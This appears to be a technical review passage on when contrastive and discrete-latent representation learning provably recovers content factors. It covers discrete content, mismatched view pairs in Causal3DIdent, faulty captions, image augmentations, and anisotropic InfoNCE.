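Most scenes contain both discrete and continuous content. Suppose that two views share the shape $c$, which has $k$ values, and a horizontal position $p$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem requires one encoder output per content factor, so two in this case. But the outputs of a smooth function of shape and position lie on only $k$ curves in the unit square, one per shape, and a distribution on curves again has an entropy of minus infinity. As before, a smooth encoder must therefore also depend on style to have finite entropy.

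An encoder with a single output can avoid this. The output $(c + p)/k$ fills the unit interval and is the same for both views, so its loss is zero, and it encodes both shape and position. However, the output $p$ also has zero loss, and it contains no information about the shape.

The proposition about bijections would exclude the second encoder if the possible contents formed one connected region. Here they form $k$ separate pieces, and an encoder can map these onto the same outputs without worsening the objective. The theorem therefore does not hold for this scene with any number of outputs. With two outputs, the representation includes style, and with one, the objective does not determine whether the representation includes shape.

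Encoders in practice usually have outputs to spare, so contamination by style is the more likely problem.

### What the simulations found

In 2023, Daunhawer and colleagues tested discrete factors in their simulation with paired modalities. Content, style and modality-specific factors each consisted of five variables. They made one group discrete at a time, with 3 to 10 classes per variable, and left the others continuous. The encoders had five outputs throughout.

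When content was continuous, the results matched the theorem. The representation predicted content with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, whether the discrete group was style or the modality-specific factors, and it predicted the discrete factors no better than chance. One would expect this from the argument about phrasings above.

With discrete content, the representation still encoded content well, but with few classes it also encoded a substantial amount of style. This amount fell considerably as the number of classes grew. Short training is unlikely to explain the encoded style, because Daunhawer and colleagues trained these encoders for 3 million steps, five times as long as the others.

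The batch size may explain why the number of classes mattered so much. Five variables with three classes each have 243 combinations. In a batch of 6,144 pairs, if all combinations are equally common, about 25 other images share any given image's content exactly. The true partner cannot be distinguished from these images by content alone, but style can help because the second view's style is a noisy copy of the first's. With ten classes each, there are 100,000 combinations, so most images have a combination that is unique in the batch, and style adds little. The sawtooth problem may also have lowered the measured style scores.

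### Captions, and a control without discrete factors

Multimodal3DIdent's captions use five types of phrasing, which are unrelated to the images. If a text encoder kept only the information shared by captions and images, a classifier using its output would guess the phrasing correctly 20% of the time. In Daunhawer and colleagues' experiments, the classifier was right 48% to 80% of the time.

They attribute this to phrasing being a discrete factor, which violates the assumption of continuous latents. Their simulation makes this doubtful, because discrete modality-specific factors did not leak when content was continuous. In an appendix they suggest that the discrete content may be responsible, which fits the entropy argument better. But that explanation doesn't account for why the image encoder, which had to encode the same 63 combinations, mostly discarded the factors that appear only in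 images. Phrasing may be so easy to detect in a caption that some trace of it remains unless training removes it, and even a faint trace would raise a classifier's accuracy.

Daunhawer and colleagues also ran a control with only continuous factors. They rendered pairs of images with a rubber teapot in one and a metal teapot in the other, both in the same position. The encoders recovered position once the encoding size was large enough. When the factors were independent, the encoders discarded style and modality-specific information at every encoding size. This suggests that discrete factors contributed to the leaks with captions, although the control also replaced text with a second image.

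In a version of Multimodal3DIdent with independent factors, all the content was also discrete, so the idealised objective would have favoured including style whatever the number of encoder outputs. In practice, the encoders captured the object's colour only when they had more than four outputs, so contamination again depended on spare capacity.

Encoders recovered shape well in these experiments, and encoders trained on three views of Causal3DIdent scenes have recovered it perfectly. In the interval example, an encoder that ignored the class and reported only style would have an alignment loss of $1/6$, which is $k^2$ times the loss of one that keeps the classes apart. The objective therefore strongly favours separating shapes whenever there is room, though some image augmentations can still cause an encoder to lose information about shape. The extra style information may not matter for classifying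 shapes, but it is more of a problem for someone who assumes that the representation will stay the same when only style changes.

### When the class ends up in the style code

Contamination can also occur in the opposite direction. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) studies generative models that give each image one code for content and another for style, then decode the pair into an image. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the content code should determine the digit.

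*Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) combined the content code of one digit with the style code of a different digit and gave the decoded image to a separate classifier. In one setting, the classifier assigned 96.5% of the images to the digit that had supplied the style code, so the decoder took the digit's identity almost entirely from the code that should have held only handwriting style.

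Swapping produced unusual pairs of codes, about twice as far from the nearest training pairs as pairs from a single image. This could account for some of the failures, but style began to dominate as soon as the style code carried a competing class, before the pairs became unfamiliar. These models do not use the contrastive objective, so the result is not evidence for the entropy argument. Swapping does show that the decoder relies on the class information in a code, whereas a probe shows only that the code contains it.

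### Mixtures and the naming of classes

Some theorists have abandoned continuous latents and built guarantees for discrete ones from the start. If every latent is discrete, the observations follow a finite mixture,

$$p(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(x \mid z),$$

with one component for each combination $z$ of latent values.

*Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) restates a classical theorem by Allman and colleagues (2009) that gives conditions for identifying a single categorical latent. The theorem requires at least three views that are independent given the class. Within each view, the distributions for the different classes must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. The data then determine how common each class is and its distribution in every view, up to the names of the classes.

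Two views give a two-way table of joint probabilities, which usually splits into $k$ components in many ways. A third view makes the table three-way, and the split is then unique under these conditions.

Three photographs of the same kind of object would qualify if position, rotation and colours were drawn independently for each one. If the photographs shared a continuous factor, such as the hue of the light, they would not be independent given the shape, and the theorem would not apply.

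When there are several discrete latents, recovering the mixture is not enough to identify them. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) points out that a single latent with many values can produce the same mixture as several latents with few. For example, if an object is a hare or a cow and stands on the left or the right, the data form four clusters, which can be labelled with two binary digits in 24 ways. Swapping the two digits, or exchanging 0 and 1 within either digit, only renames the latents or their values, so the labellings fall into three groups of eight, and each group describes the data differently. One description uses shape and side. Another uses shape and the contrived property "hare on the left or cow on the right", and it fits the four clusters equally well.

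### Sparse links between latents and observations

To rule out such descriptions, recent theories assume that each observed variable depends on only a few latents. A measurement that depends only on side in the natural description depends on both digits in the odd one, so the odd description has more links.

*Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) applies this idea to models with several layers of binary latents. Each layer is smaller than the one below it, and the bottom layer is the observed data, which may be continuous, counts or binary. Each variable depends on a weighted sum of the latents in the layer above, and variables in the same layer are independent given those latents.

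The first theorem assumes that the number of latents in each layer is known. Every latent must have at least two "pure children", meaning variables in the layer below that depend only on it. The remaining variables must distinguish any two combinations of latent values, which a third pure child for each latent would ensure. A condition on the signs of the weights rules out swapping a latent's 0 and 1 values. The distribution of the data then determines all the weights and links, up to the order of the latents within each layer.

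A second theorem does not require pure children. It requires two separate groups of variables in the layer below, each of which can be matched one to one with the latents along existing links, and a third group in which every latent has at least one child. But its guarantee is only generic, meaning that it can fail on a set of parameter values with probability zero.

The proof works upwards from the data. It uses the uniqueness result for three-way tables to identify the distribution of the lowest latent layer, then repeats the argument for the next layer up, treating the lower one as observed. Estimation errors also accumulate upwards. In simulations with five latent layers, Lee and Gu's algorithm recovered the links next to the data almost perfectly with 500 samples, but for the deepest layer it classified only 64% of possible links correctly with 16,000 samples. Every layer is identifiable,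 but the sample size needed to recover it can differ greatly between layers.

Lee and Gu also fitted a model with seven binary latents to images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3. A decision tree using only these seven values identified 92.6% of test digits correctly, compared with 92.0% for a variational autoencoder. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the model found eight topics with no overlap among their most characteristic words. These results show that the representations are useful and easy to interpret, but they can't confirm that the latents are correct, because neither dataset comes with true latents.

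Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, allow the latents to cause one another and recover the causal graph as well. They argue that discrete latents have a more stable meaning than continuous ones. A theorem about continuous latents typically allows each coordinate to stretch, so a threshold such as "above 0.5" may mean something different after retraining, whereas with discrete latents only the names can change. This is an advantage for a factor such as whether a student has mastered algebra, but less helpful for a teapot's position, which has no natural classes.

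Their main theorem concerns binary latents, and its central requirements are as follows:

- Every combination of latent values has positive probability, and the causal graph captures exactly the independences among the latents.
- The observed variables include two separate sets in which each latent has a variable of its own that depends on it, possibly along with other latents. Each latent also affects at least one variable outside these sets.
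- No latent's set of affected variables contains another's. This is called the subset condition.
- Each observed variable responds most strongly when all the latents that affect it are switched on.

The proof shows how much each assumption contributes. Four binary latents have 16 combinations of values, and the mixture alone leaves about 21 trillion ways to relabel them. The sparse links and the subset condition reduce these to 384, which reorder the latents and flip their values. The last requirement excludes the flips, leaving only the 24 reorderings. Zhang and colleagues construct an example that violates only the subset condition and is unidentifiable for a whole region of parameter values.

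For latents with more than two values, they prove a similar result that requires at least $2\sum_k \lceil \log_2 M_k \rceil + 1$ observed variables, where $M_k$ is the number of values of latent $k$. A shape latent with seven values and two position latents with three values each would need at least 15 observed variables. This result assumes that the values are ordered, but shapes have no order. A corollary removes that assumption and allows a much more general function from latents to observations. It leaves the names of the values undetermined, which is harmless for shapes. The links between latents and observed variables must still be sparse, and each observed variable must change whenever any latent linked to it changes.

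In simulations that satisfied stricter conditions than the theorem requires, Zhang and colleagues' method recovered five-latent graphs from 10,000 samples without error, while an earlier clustering-based method made about 22 errors per graph. With 13 latents and 7,000 samples, their method made about one error on an 81-link graph when the observations were continuous, and about 14 when they were binary.

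Zhang and colleagues also generated 10,000 images of a seesaw with four balls, in which two balls on one side make it more likely that a third rises and reveals a fourth. Their method recovered the causal graph exactly, even though one combination, a visible fourth ball with the seesaw down, had probability zero, which violates the theorem's first requirement. But the task was much easier than finding factors in ordinary images. They gave the method the number of latents, removed everything except the balls, and reduced each image to a 16-by-16 grid of black or white cells. Most cells could contain at most one ball, so the links were sparse by design.

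Scenes like those in Causal3DIdent do not have this structure. Any pixel that the object can cover depends on its shape, position, rotation and hue, so no pixel is a pure child of shape. Shape and position also affect largely the same pixels, which conflicts with the subset condition. The pixels are not independent given the shape either, because they share all the continuous factors. These theories are better suited to data such as test answers, where a question may involve only one or two skills.

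They also don't cover scenes with both discrete and continuous latents. Lee and Gu mention a 2024 framework by Kong and colleagues that allows both, but describe its guarantee as weaker and its conditions as less explicit.

### Recovering a coarse version of a continuous factor

Another approach keeps the latents continuous but aims to recover only which of several ranges each one falls into. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) prove that this is possible from single, unlabelled images for any smooth and smoothly invertible mixing function, even if the factors are not independent.

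The theorem relies on jumps in the density of the latents. Suppose teapots are common in the left third of the scene, rare in the middle and common again on the right, with abrupt changes at the boundaries. A smooth invertible map can stretch and bend this density, but it only multiplies the density's values by a continuous factor, so it cannot create or remove a jump. The jumps therefore remain in the distribution of the images.

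Each jump must occur at a fixed value of one factor, whatever the values of the others, and every factor must have at least one jump. The jumps then form a grid aligned with the axes. The region of possible latents must be connected, and the grid must have a "backbone", which consists of one jump from each axis, all meeting at a single point. Each jump in the backbone must cross every jump on the other axes. If an encoder is smooth and invertible and its outputs also have jumps along an axis-aligned grid, the cells of its grid match the true cells, up to the order and direction of the axes. In the example, the encoder recovers left, middle and right, though possibly reversed. It may distort positions within each third and mix them with other factors.

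This result does not contradict Hyvärinen and Pajunen's impossibility result, because it gives a weaker guarantee under stronger assumptions. Rotating two Gaussian latents leaves their density unchanged, but rotating a density whose jumps form a grid tilts the grid, and the tilt would be visible in the encoder's outputs.

The theorem does not apply to object shape. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state that they do not aim to identify factors whose true values are discrete. Treating shape as an extreme case in which the density falls to zero between classes would split the region of possible latents into separate pieces, which the theorem excludes.

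As evidence that suitable jumps in density exist, Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that people and objects tend to be either upright or lying down and are seldom tilted at 45 degrees. They also found that the joint density of planet size and star brightness changes sharply along an approximate grid in a NASA catalogue of planets outside the solar system. Their main experiment was a proof of concept with two correlated factors and a linear mixing function. A method that aligned the steepest changes in density with the axes recovered the grid, whereas linear ICA left the factors rotated and sheared. Density estimates from finite data have steep slopes instead of true jumps. Barin-Pacela and colleagues leave a practical training method for nonlinear mixing to future work.

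## Finite image sets and pairs that do not match exactly

Theorem 4.4 requires the two views of a pair to have exactly the same content. A renderer can easily produce such a pair by drawing the scene twice with the same content and different styles. But rendering is slow, so the experiments on Causal3DIdent took the second view from a fixed set of already rendered images. The best match in that set usually differs slightly from the intended image.

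### How researchers pair stored images

Suppose we want a second view of a scene in which only the positions differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues keep the original hues and rotations and draw new positions from a bell curve centred on the old ones. They then retrieve the stored image whose latents are closest to this full set of values in Euclidean distance. Yao and colleagues also retrieve the closest stored image, but draw the new values uniformly from the whole range.

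The Euclidean search gives every factor the same weight, whether it is supposed to change or not, so a small error in hue counts as much as an equally small error in position. Yao and colleagues report that the factors they meant to hold fixed often shift a little. In one of their examples, the third view should have had the same hues as the first, but they differed slightly.

Dependencies between factors make good matches rarer. In Causal3DIdent, an object's usual position depends on its shape and the spotlight's position. New object positions drawn without regard to shape and spotlight can produce a combination that hardly any stored image has, and the nearest image may then be wrong in several factors.

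Von Kügelgen and colleagues spent about 150 hours creating the dataset on one graphics card. Its test set has 25,000 images, as many as 3DIdent's. If its training set also matches 3DIdent's, at 250,000 images, each image took about two seconds. Yao and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or 38 million examples in all. At that rate, rendering a new partner for each example would have taken more than two years on the same card. Cropping or recolouring a single image avoids searching for a partner, but it doesn't give the same control over which factors change.

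### How close the nearest image is

Each continuous latent runs from −1 to 1, so each axis has length 2. If 250,000 images formed a regular grid in ten dimensions, the spacing along each axis would be

$$\frac{2}{250{,}000^{1/10}} \approx 0.58.$$

This is more than a quarter of the range, so each axis would have only three or four grid positions. A spacing of 1% of the range would need 100 positions on each of ten axes, or $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ images.

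The spacing overstates the typical error in a single factor, because the search picks the nearest of many candidates. For independent, uniformly distributed latents, the nearest of 250,000 random points lies about 0.5 from the target. This distance, spread over ten axes, gives an error of about 0.16 per factor, or 8% of the factor's range. The error is somewhat larger near the edges of the range. If the partner must also have the same shape, only about 36,000 candidates remain, and the typical error rises to about 10%.

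A larger dataset would help very little, since ten times as many images would reduce these distances by only a fifth. Changing the search would help more. The style factors are supposed to be random, so the search doesn't need to match them to particular values. When only the four position factors change (three for the object and one for the spotlight), the search could compare just the three hues and three rotation angles. By the same calculation, the typical error in each shared factor would fall from 0.16 to about 0.07, without rendering any new images.

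### Which factors still count as content

The renderer drew hues and angles from a continuous range, so two different stored images almost never have exactly the same value of either. Under a literal reading of the theorem, every continuous factor in these experiments is therefore style, however small the mismatch. Only shape can be content, because it has seven values and two images can share one exactly. But the theorem doesn't cover discrete content, so it gives no guarantee for encoders trained on retrieved pairs.

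Multimodal3DIdent has the opposite problem, since its categorical positions can match exactly but are not continuous.

A small mismatch between views changes the loss much less abruptly than it changes whether a factor counts as content under the theorem. If a factor is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the two views differ in it by 8% of its range, an output that records it has an alignment loss of $0.08^2$, or about 0.006. An output that records a freshly drawn style factor has a loss of $1/6$, about 26 times as much. This suggests that mismatches of this size should make the encoded continuous content less precise but not remove it.

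### What an encoder recovered from such pairs

Yao and colleagues trained encoders with eight outputs on three views of each Causal3DIdent scene, and changed different groups of factors in different runs. The table shows their scores for the run in which only positions changed. The last column gives the score achievable from the object's shape alone. These values follow from the distributions that von Kügelgen and colleagues specify for the dataset, if all seven shapes are equally common.

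| Factor | Role | Score | Score from shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Content | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background hue | Content | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Object hue | Content | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Spotlight hue | Content | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Object rotation (three angles) | Content | 0.26, 0.29, 0.27 | 0.28 for each |
| Object position (x, y, z) | Style | 0.00, 0.46, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.46, 0.00 |
| Spotlight position | Style | 0.00 | 0.00 |

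The encoder discarded style, as the theorem predicts. The one style score above zero, for the object's y-position, is what shape alone would give. But the encoder also lost most of the content. The score for the spotlight's hue is zero, and the scores for object hue and rotation are close to what shape alone would give. Of the six continuous factors that should have been content, the encoder seems to have kept only the background hue.

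Yao and colleagues believe that imperfect matching hurt the recovery of content, and they cite object hue as an example. They did not train a comparison encoder on exactly matched pairs, so they did not isolate the effect of imperfect matching. There are good reasons to doubt that it is the main cause.

The background and spotlight hues follow the same uniform distribution, and the search weights them equally, so their matching errors should be about the same size. Yet one hue scored 0.92 and the other 0.00. Matching errors alone cannot explain this difference, though they may have contributed, for instance by making a faint factor not worth encoding.

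The results for the spotlight's position are just as hard to reconcile with the matching explanation. The position should be content both when only hues change and when only rotations change. Yao and colleagues' encoders recovered it with a score of 0.82 in the first case but only 0.06 in the second. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed only rotations, their encoder reached 0.90, even though they also used retrieved pairs.

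They trained with InfoNCE, whereas Yao and colleagues used Barlow Twins. This loss is lowest when each output correlates perfectly between the two views and not at all with the other outputs. Uncorrelated outputs need not be independent, so several of them can encode the same factor in different ways. Seven shapes allow six mutually uncorrelated outputs that depend on shape alone. The background hue $b$ can supply two more, such as $b$ itself and a centred version of $b^2$, for a total of eight, the number Yao and colleagues used. An encoder that recorded only shape and background hue could therefore minimise the Barlow Twins loss even if every pair matched exactly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also caution that an encoder can minimise this loss without minimising the theorem's objective.

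This loophole would explain the table well, but it can't be the only reason content goes missing, because the same thing happens with InfoNCE. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed only positions, background hue scored 0.97, object hue 0.46, spotlight hue 0.00 and rotation 0.29. They suggest that training compared each image with too few others. If shape and background hue are enough to pick out the right partner in a batch, encoding the remaining content hardly lowers the loss.

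Their measurements one layer earlier support this explanation for some factors. In that layer, which has 100 outputs, object hue scored 0.82 and the rotation angles scored between 0.55 and 0.64. The network had extracted this information despite the imperfect pairs, and most of it disappeared only in the final eight outputs. But the earlier layer also contained a lot of style information. The object's x-position, which was style in this run, scored 0.78 there and 0.01 in the final layer.

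Spotlight hue scored only 0.18 even in the earlier layer, so it may be hard to see in these scenes. However, an encoder trained on the teapot images of 3DIdent recovered all ten factors, including spotlight hue, almost completely.

### An experiment that would settle the question

To isolate the effect of matching, one could train the same encoder on two sets of pairs. The first would contain images paired by retrieval. The second would pair each original image with a newly rendered one that has the original's exact content and the retrieved partner's style, so the two sets would differ only in how well the content matches. Rendering one partner for each of 250,000 images would take about 140 hours, slightly less than rendering the original dataset.

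If imperfect matching is the main problem, the exact pairs should raise the scores for object hue and rotation well above those from shape alone. If the main problem is instead the Barlow Twins loophole or the small number of comparison images, the scores should hardly change. Running the comparison with both losses and several batch sizes would be best, since a loss that does not require the missing content could hide any benefit of better matching. Further sets with deliberate errors of, say, 2%, 4% and 8% would show how quickly recovery deteriorates.

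Daunhawer and colleagues have in effect run part of the half of this experiment that uses exactly matched pairs. In their control with rubber and metal teapots, the object's position was identical in both images of every pair, and the encoder recovered it. By contrast, with retrieved pairs in which only hues changed, Yao and colleagues report a score of 0.00 for the object's z-position, although it should have been content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues report 0.15, which they call inexplicable.

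This contrast is only partial evidence for the matching explanation. Position was the only content in the teapot control, so the encoder's outputs did not also have to represent shape or background hue. The hues were style, so the control cannot show whether exact pairs would have preserved the object's hue. Daunhawer and colleagues also did not run a corresponding experiment with retrieved pairs. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiment, z-position scored 0.88 one layer before the output, so the encoder could evidently learn it from imperfect pairs.

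### Captions that omit or misstate

With natural data, nobody can measure the mismatch directly, because the true latents are unknown. Daunhawer and colleagues note that measurement errors, occlusion and mistakes in data collection can accidentally make content differ between views. They say such differences blur the line between content and style, and suggest studying the case where every factor is shared only imperfectly.

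These problems don't all violate the same premise. If a tree hides the object in one photograph, that photograph no longer determines the object's shape, so the mixing function is not invertible. Sensor noise is harmless to the theorem if the noisy image still determines the exact content, because the noise then counts as another latent specific to that view. If the noise obscures the content, invertibility fails again. A caption that calls a black cat red is readable, but it violates a different premise because its content differs from the image's.

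Faulty captions are common. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, cite a large video dataset in which more than half of the captions did not match their clips. They extend the theory to image-caption pairs with two kinds of fault. Under "selection bias", the caption omits some factors. Under "perturbation bias", it sometimes gives a factor the wrong value. In their example, the factors are shape, size and colour. The image shows a large black cat, but the caption describes a red cat and doesn't mention its size, so only shape is free of both faults.

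In their model, the image depends on all the meaningful factors $s$ and on image-specific factors such as camera noise. The text depends on a subset of $s$, possibly with altered values, and on text-specific factors such as tone. The other conditions resemble those of Theorem 4.4, but when a caption misstates a factor, the wrong value must be able to fall anywhere in that factor's range. The meaningful factors may influence one another in any way.

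Cai and colleagues prove that encoders minimising alignment minus entropy then depend only on the factors that captions neither omit nor misstate. The map from these factors to the encoder's outputs is locally invertible around almost every point. This is weaker than the invertibility in Theorem 4.4, because two quite different contents could still produce the same output. The result also concerns the population objective, and Cai and colleagues point out that the contrastive loss used in practice may not have the same minimisers.

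Whether an omission does harm depends on the task. If captions never mention the background, the ideal encoder discards it. This helps a classifier recognise animals in unfamiliar surroundings, but it is a serious loss for someone searching a photo collection for beaches. Cai and colleagues use this to reconcile two views of mismatched captions, that they are noise to remove and that they help make representations robust. On their account, captions should reliably state any factor the task needs, and deliberately varying a factor in the captions is a way to remove it from the representation.

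The theorem does not apply to the retrieved pairs in Causal3DIdent. It requires all factors to be continuous and at least one factor that captions always state correctly, but in retrieved pairs every continuous factor is slightly wrong. The theorem also assumes that every caption omits the same factors, whereas in a real collection one caption may mention colour and the next may not.

The result also does not depend on how often or how badly a caption is wrong. Suppose hue is uniform between 0 and 1, and 1% of captions give a random hue while the rest are exact. The ideal encoder then no longer keeps hue. Yet with squared distance, an output that recorded hue would have an alignment loss of only 1% of $1/6$, or about 0.0017. An encoder could come very close to the minimum loss and still encode hue, which the theorem excludes.

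## Image augmentations and uneven change between views

Most image encoders train on randomly altered copies of each image, rather than on retrieved pairs or captions. These alterations are called augmentations. Reizinger and colleagues cite evaluations in which the choice of augmentations affected results more than the choice of training method.

Augmentations act on pixels, but the theorems describe views in terms of latent factors. To connect the two, von Kügelgen and colleagues imagine altering the image and then inverting the renderer to see which factors have changed. This description fits real augmentations poorly, for three reasons.

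An augmentation usually changes several factors together. Rotating an image by 90 degrees changes the object's apparent orientation and moves the object to another part of the frame. A hue shift usually changes every pixel's hue by the same amount, so the object and background both change hue but the difference between them stays fixed. These linked changes violate the premise that style factors vary freely.

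Augmentations also produce images that the renderer never would. A small crop may show only bare ground. Colour distortion creates a wide range of colours, although hue is the only property of colour that varies in Causal3DIdent. No latent values in the model generate such images, so we cannot say which latents the augmentation left unchanged.

Augmentations change some factors much more than others. Heavy cropping can move an object right across the frame, blurring softens its edges moderately, and neither is meant to change what the object is. A division into content and style has only two levels, "exactly fixed" and "free to vary".

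### Altering the picture and altering the scene

In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues compared augmentations with direct changes to the latents. They trained the same kind of encoder, with eight outputs and the InfoNCE loss, on Causal3DIdent pairs made each way. In the table, "scene" refers to pairs made by changing the latents and "picture" to pairs made by altering the pixels. The shape score is classification accuracy, and guessing would give 0.14. The other scores are $R^2$ values.

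| How the views differ | Shape | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene: hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Picture: colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Scene: positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Picture: large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
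| Picture: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Scene: positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Picture: small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Augmenting the image and changing the scene have similar effects on some factors. Colour distortion removes information about hue, much as changing the hues in the scene does, and crops remove most information about object position. But the encoder always learned the object's shape when the scene changed, and often failed to learn it when only the image was augmented. Rotating the image gave a shape score of 0.33, compared with 1.00 for rotating the object.

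None of these augmentations is supposed to change the object's shape, so according to the theorem the encoder should keep it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the encoder learned shortcuts, which are features that solve the training task without the information it was hoped to learn. Two crops of one picture have the same background hue, which is usually enough to pick out the right partner from a batch. The encoder trained on small crops recorded the background hue perfectly and, judging by the scores, nothing else. Even one layer earlier, its shape score was only 0.20.

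Colour distortion prevents an encoder from matching two views of an image by hue, but it leaves the object's outline on the same pixels, so the encoder can still match them by position. Adding crops removes both shortcuts and makes shape useful for matching the views. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) describes the same problem more generally. If augmentations are too weak to change an image's low-level statistics, an encoder can satisfy the objective by recording only those statistics.

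The encoder also kept background hue when positions changed in the scene, but hue did not act as a shortcut there, possibly because those pairs were retrieved and matched only roughly, so hue alone could not reliably identify the partner. If so, the imperfect matching helped the encoder learn shape.

The shortcut account explains why combining small crops with colour distortion makes shape decodable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also conclude that this combination isolates class as the only content, but their scores contradict this. The representation still predicted the spotlight's position with an $R^2$ of 0.93. It predicted the object's z-position with an $R^2$ of 0.70, and because z-position is independent of every other factor in the dataset, the encoder must have extracted it from the images. Crops move the object within the frame but leave its shading and perspective largely intact,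 and these may reveal where the object and the light are.

Adding picture rotation to this combination made the encoder keep background hue again. The theory doesn't predict this, because a further augmentation can only add to the factors that vary, so it can't turn style back into content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that crops and rotations make the encoder more likely to record background hue, colour distortion makes it less likely, and using all three weakens the effect of each. This is plausible, but it depends on a balance between competing influences on training, which the theorem doesn't model.

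The results for small crops seem robust. Von Kügelgen and colleagues obtained a shape score of 0.15 when they replaced InfoNCE with Barlow Twins, and Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (*InfoNCE*, 2025) again found 0.14 with the original loss. The result for colour is less stable. With colour jitter alone, Rusak and colleagues' InfoNCE encoder classified 90% of shapes correctly, compared with 42% in 2021. The earlier colour distortion also removed all colour from some images, and the later encoder had eleven outputs instead of eight. Neither team tested whether these differences explain the gap.

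Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tried augmentations on MPI3D-real, which contains over a million photographs of objects moved by a robotic arm. Colour distortion again removed background colour (0.09) and kept much of the horizontal position (0.60), while large crops kept all of the background colour (1.00) and less of the position (0.37). Shape never scored above 0.03, even when they combined crops with colour distortion. But the images are only 64 pixels wide, and even a network trained with the correct answers scored only 0.25 on shape from the unaltered photographs. The experiment therefore supports the pattern for colour and position but gives little evidence about shape.

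### One rate of change for every factor

The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues does not divide factors into content and style. It lets all of them change between views, but by the same amount. The latents are uniformly distributed on a unit sphere, and the second view follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on the sphere:

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}.$$

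When the concentration $\kappa$ is large, the second view stays close to the first. Because $\kappa$ is a single number, this closeness is equal in every direction, and such a model is called isotropic.

The proof begins by letting the number of comparison images in InfoNCE grow to infinity. In this limit, the loss measures how well a bell curve built from the encoder's outputs matches the true distribution of second views. The two agree at the minimum, so the map $h$ from true to learned latents preserves all dot products up to a constant factor. On a sphere, only an orthogonal map, which rotates or reflects the whole space, does this. The encoder therefore recovers every factor up to one rotation or reflection and a rescaling.

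The bell curve's exact form matters little in practice. In simulations with ten latents, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak, and still recovered the latents with a linear $R^2$ above 99%. But these distributions also changed all latents by the same amount, so the simulations did not test uneven change.

### A separate rate for each factor

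Rusak and colleagues give each factor its own concentration $\lambda_i > 0$:

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i(\tilde z_i - z_i)^2\right).$$

A factor with a high concentration barely changes between views and so resembles content, while one with a low concentration resembles style. Rusak and colleagues' loss, AnInfoNCE (short for anisotropic InfoNCE), learns a weight $\hat\lambda_i$ for each output along with the encoder $g$:

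$$\mathcal{L}(g, \hat\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \frac{e^{-d(x,\tilde x)}}{e^{-d(x,\tilde x)} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-d(x,x_j^-)}}\right], \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_i \hat\lambda_i\,(g_i(x) - g_i(x'))^2.$$

The images $x_j^-$ are the $M$ unpaired images in the comparison. Unlike in ordinary InfoNCE, a difference in one output can count for more than an equal difference in another.

The theorem still assumes the uniform distribution on the sphere. It also assumes that the renderer is continuous and invertible and that the encoder is continuous, with outputs on a sphere of the same dimension. When an encoder and weights minimise the loss, the learned weights equal the true concentrations up to their order. The map from true to learned latents is also block-orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects factors only within groups that have equal concentrations.

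To prove this, Rusak and colleagues first show that the loss is lowest when the score $-d$ equals the logarithm of a ratio, up to a term that depends only on $x$. The ratio compares how likely an image is as a partner of $x$ with how likely it is as a random comparison image. Unlike the earlier proof, this step works for any number of comparison images. It implies that, at the minimum,

$$\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\,(h_i(\tilde z) - h_i(z))^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\tilde z_i - z_i)^2$$

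for every pair of latent vectors. A map that preserves weighted distances in this way must be linear, and because its outputs lie on the sphere, it must be orthogonal.

A small example shows why factors with unequal concentrations cannot mix. Suppose two factors have concentrations of 5 and 25, and an encoder rotates them by 45 degrees. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes in its two outputs, the right-hand side becomes $15a^2 + 15b^2 - 20ab$. The loss has no term in $ab$, so no choice of weights can reproduce this expression. If the concentrations were equal, the $ab$ term would vanish and the loss could not rule out the rotation. When all concentrations differ, this unevenness lets the encoder recover each factor separately, up to order and sign.

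Both earlier models appear as limits of the new one. If every $\lambda_i$ equals the same $\lambda$, the sum becomes $2\lambda(1 - z^\top\tilde z)$, which is Zimmermann and colleagues' model with $\kappa = 2\lambda$. If the concentrations of some factors grow without bound, those factors stop changing and become content in von Kügelgen and colleagues' sense. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not strictly cover this second limit, because it requires finite concentrations. Their model is also narrower than von Kügelgen and colleagues', which allows dependent factors with almost any smooth density. AnInfoNCE's ideal encoder keeps every factor that the views share even loosely, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues' excludes style.

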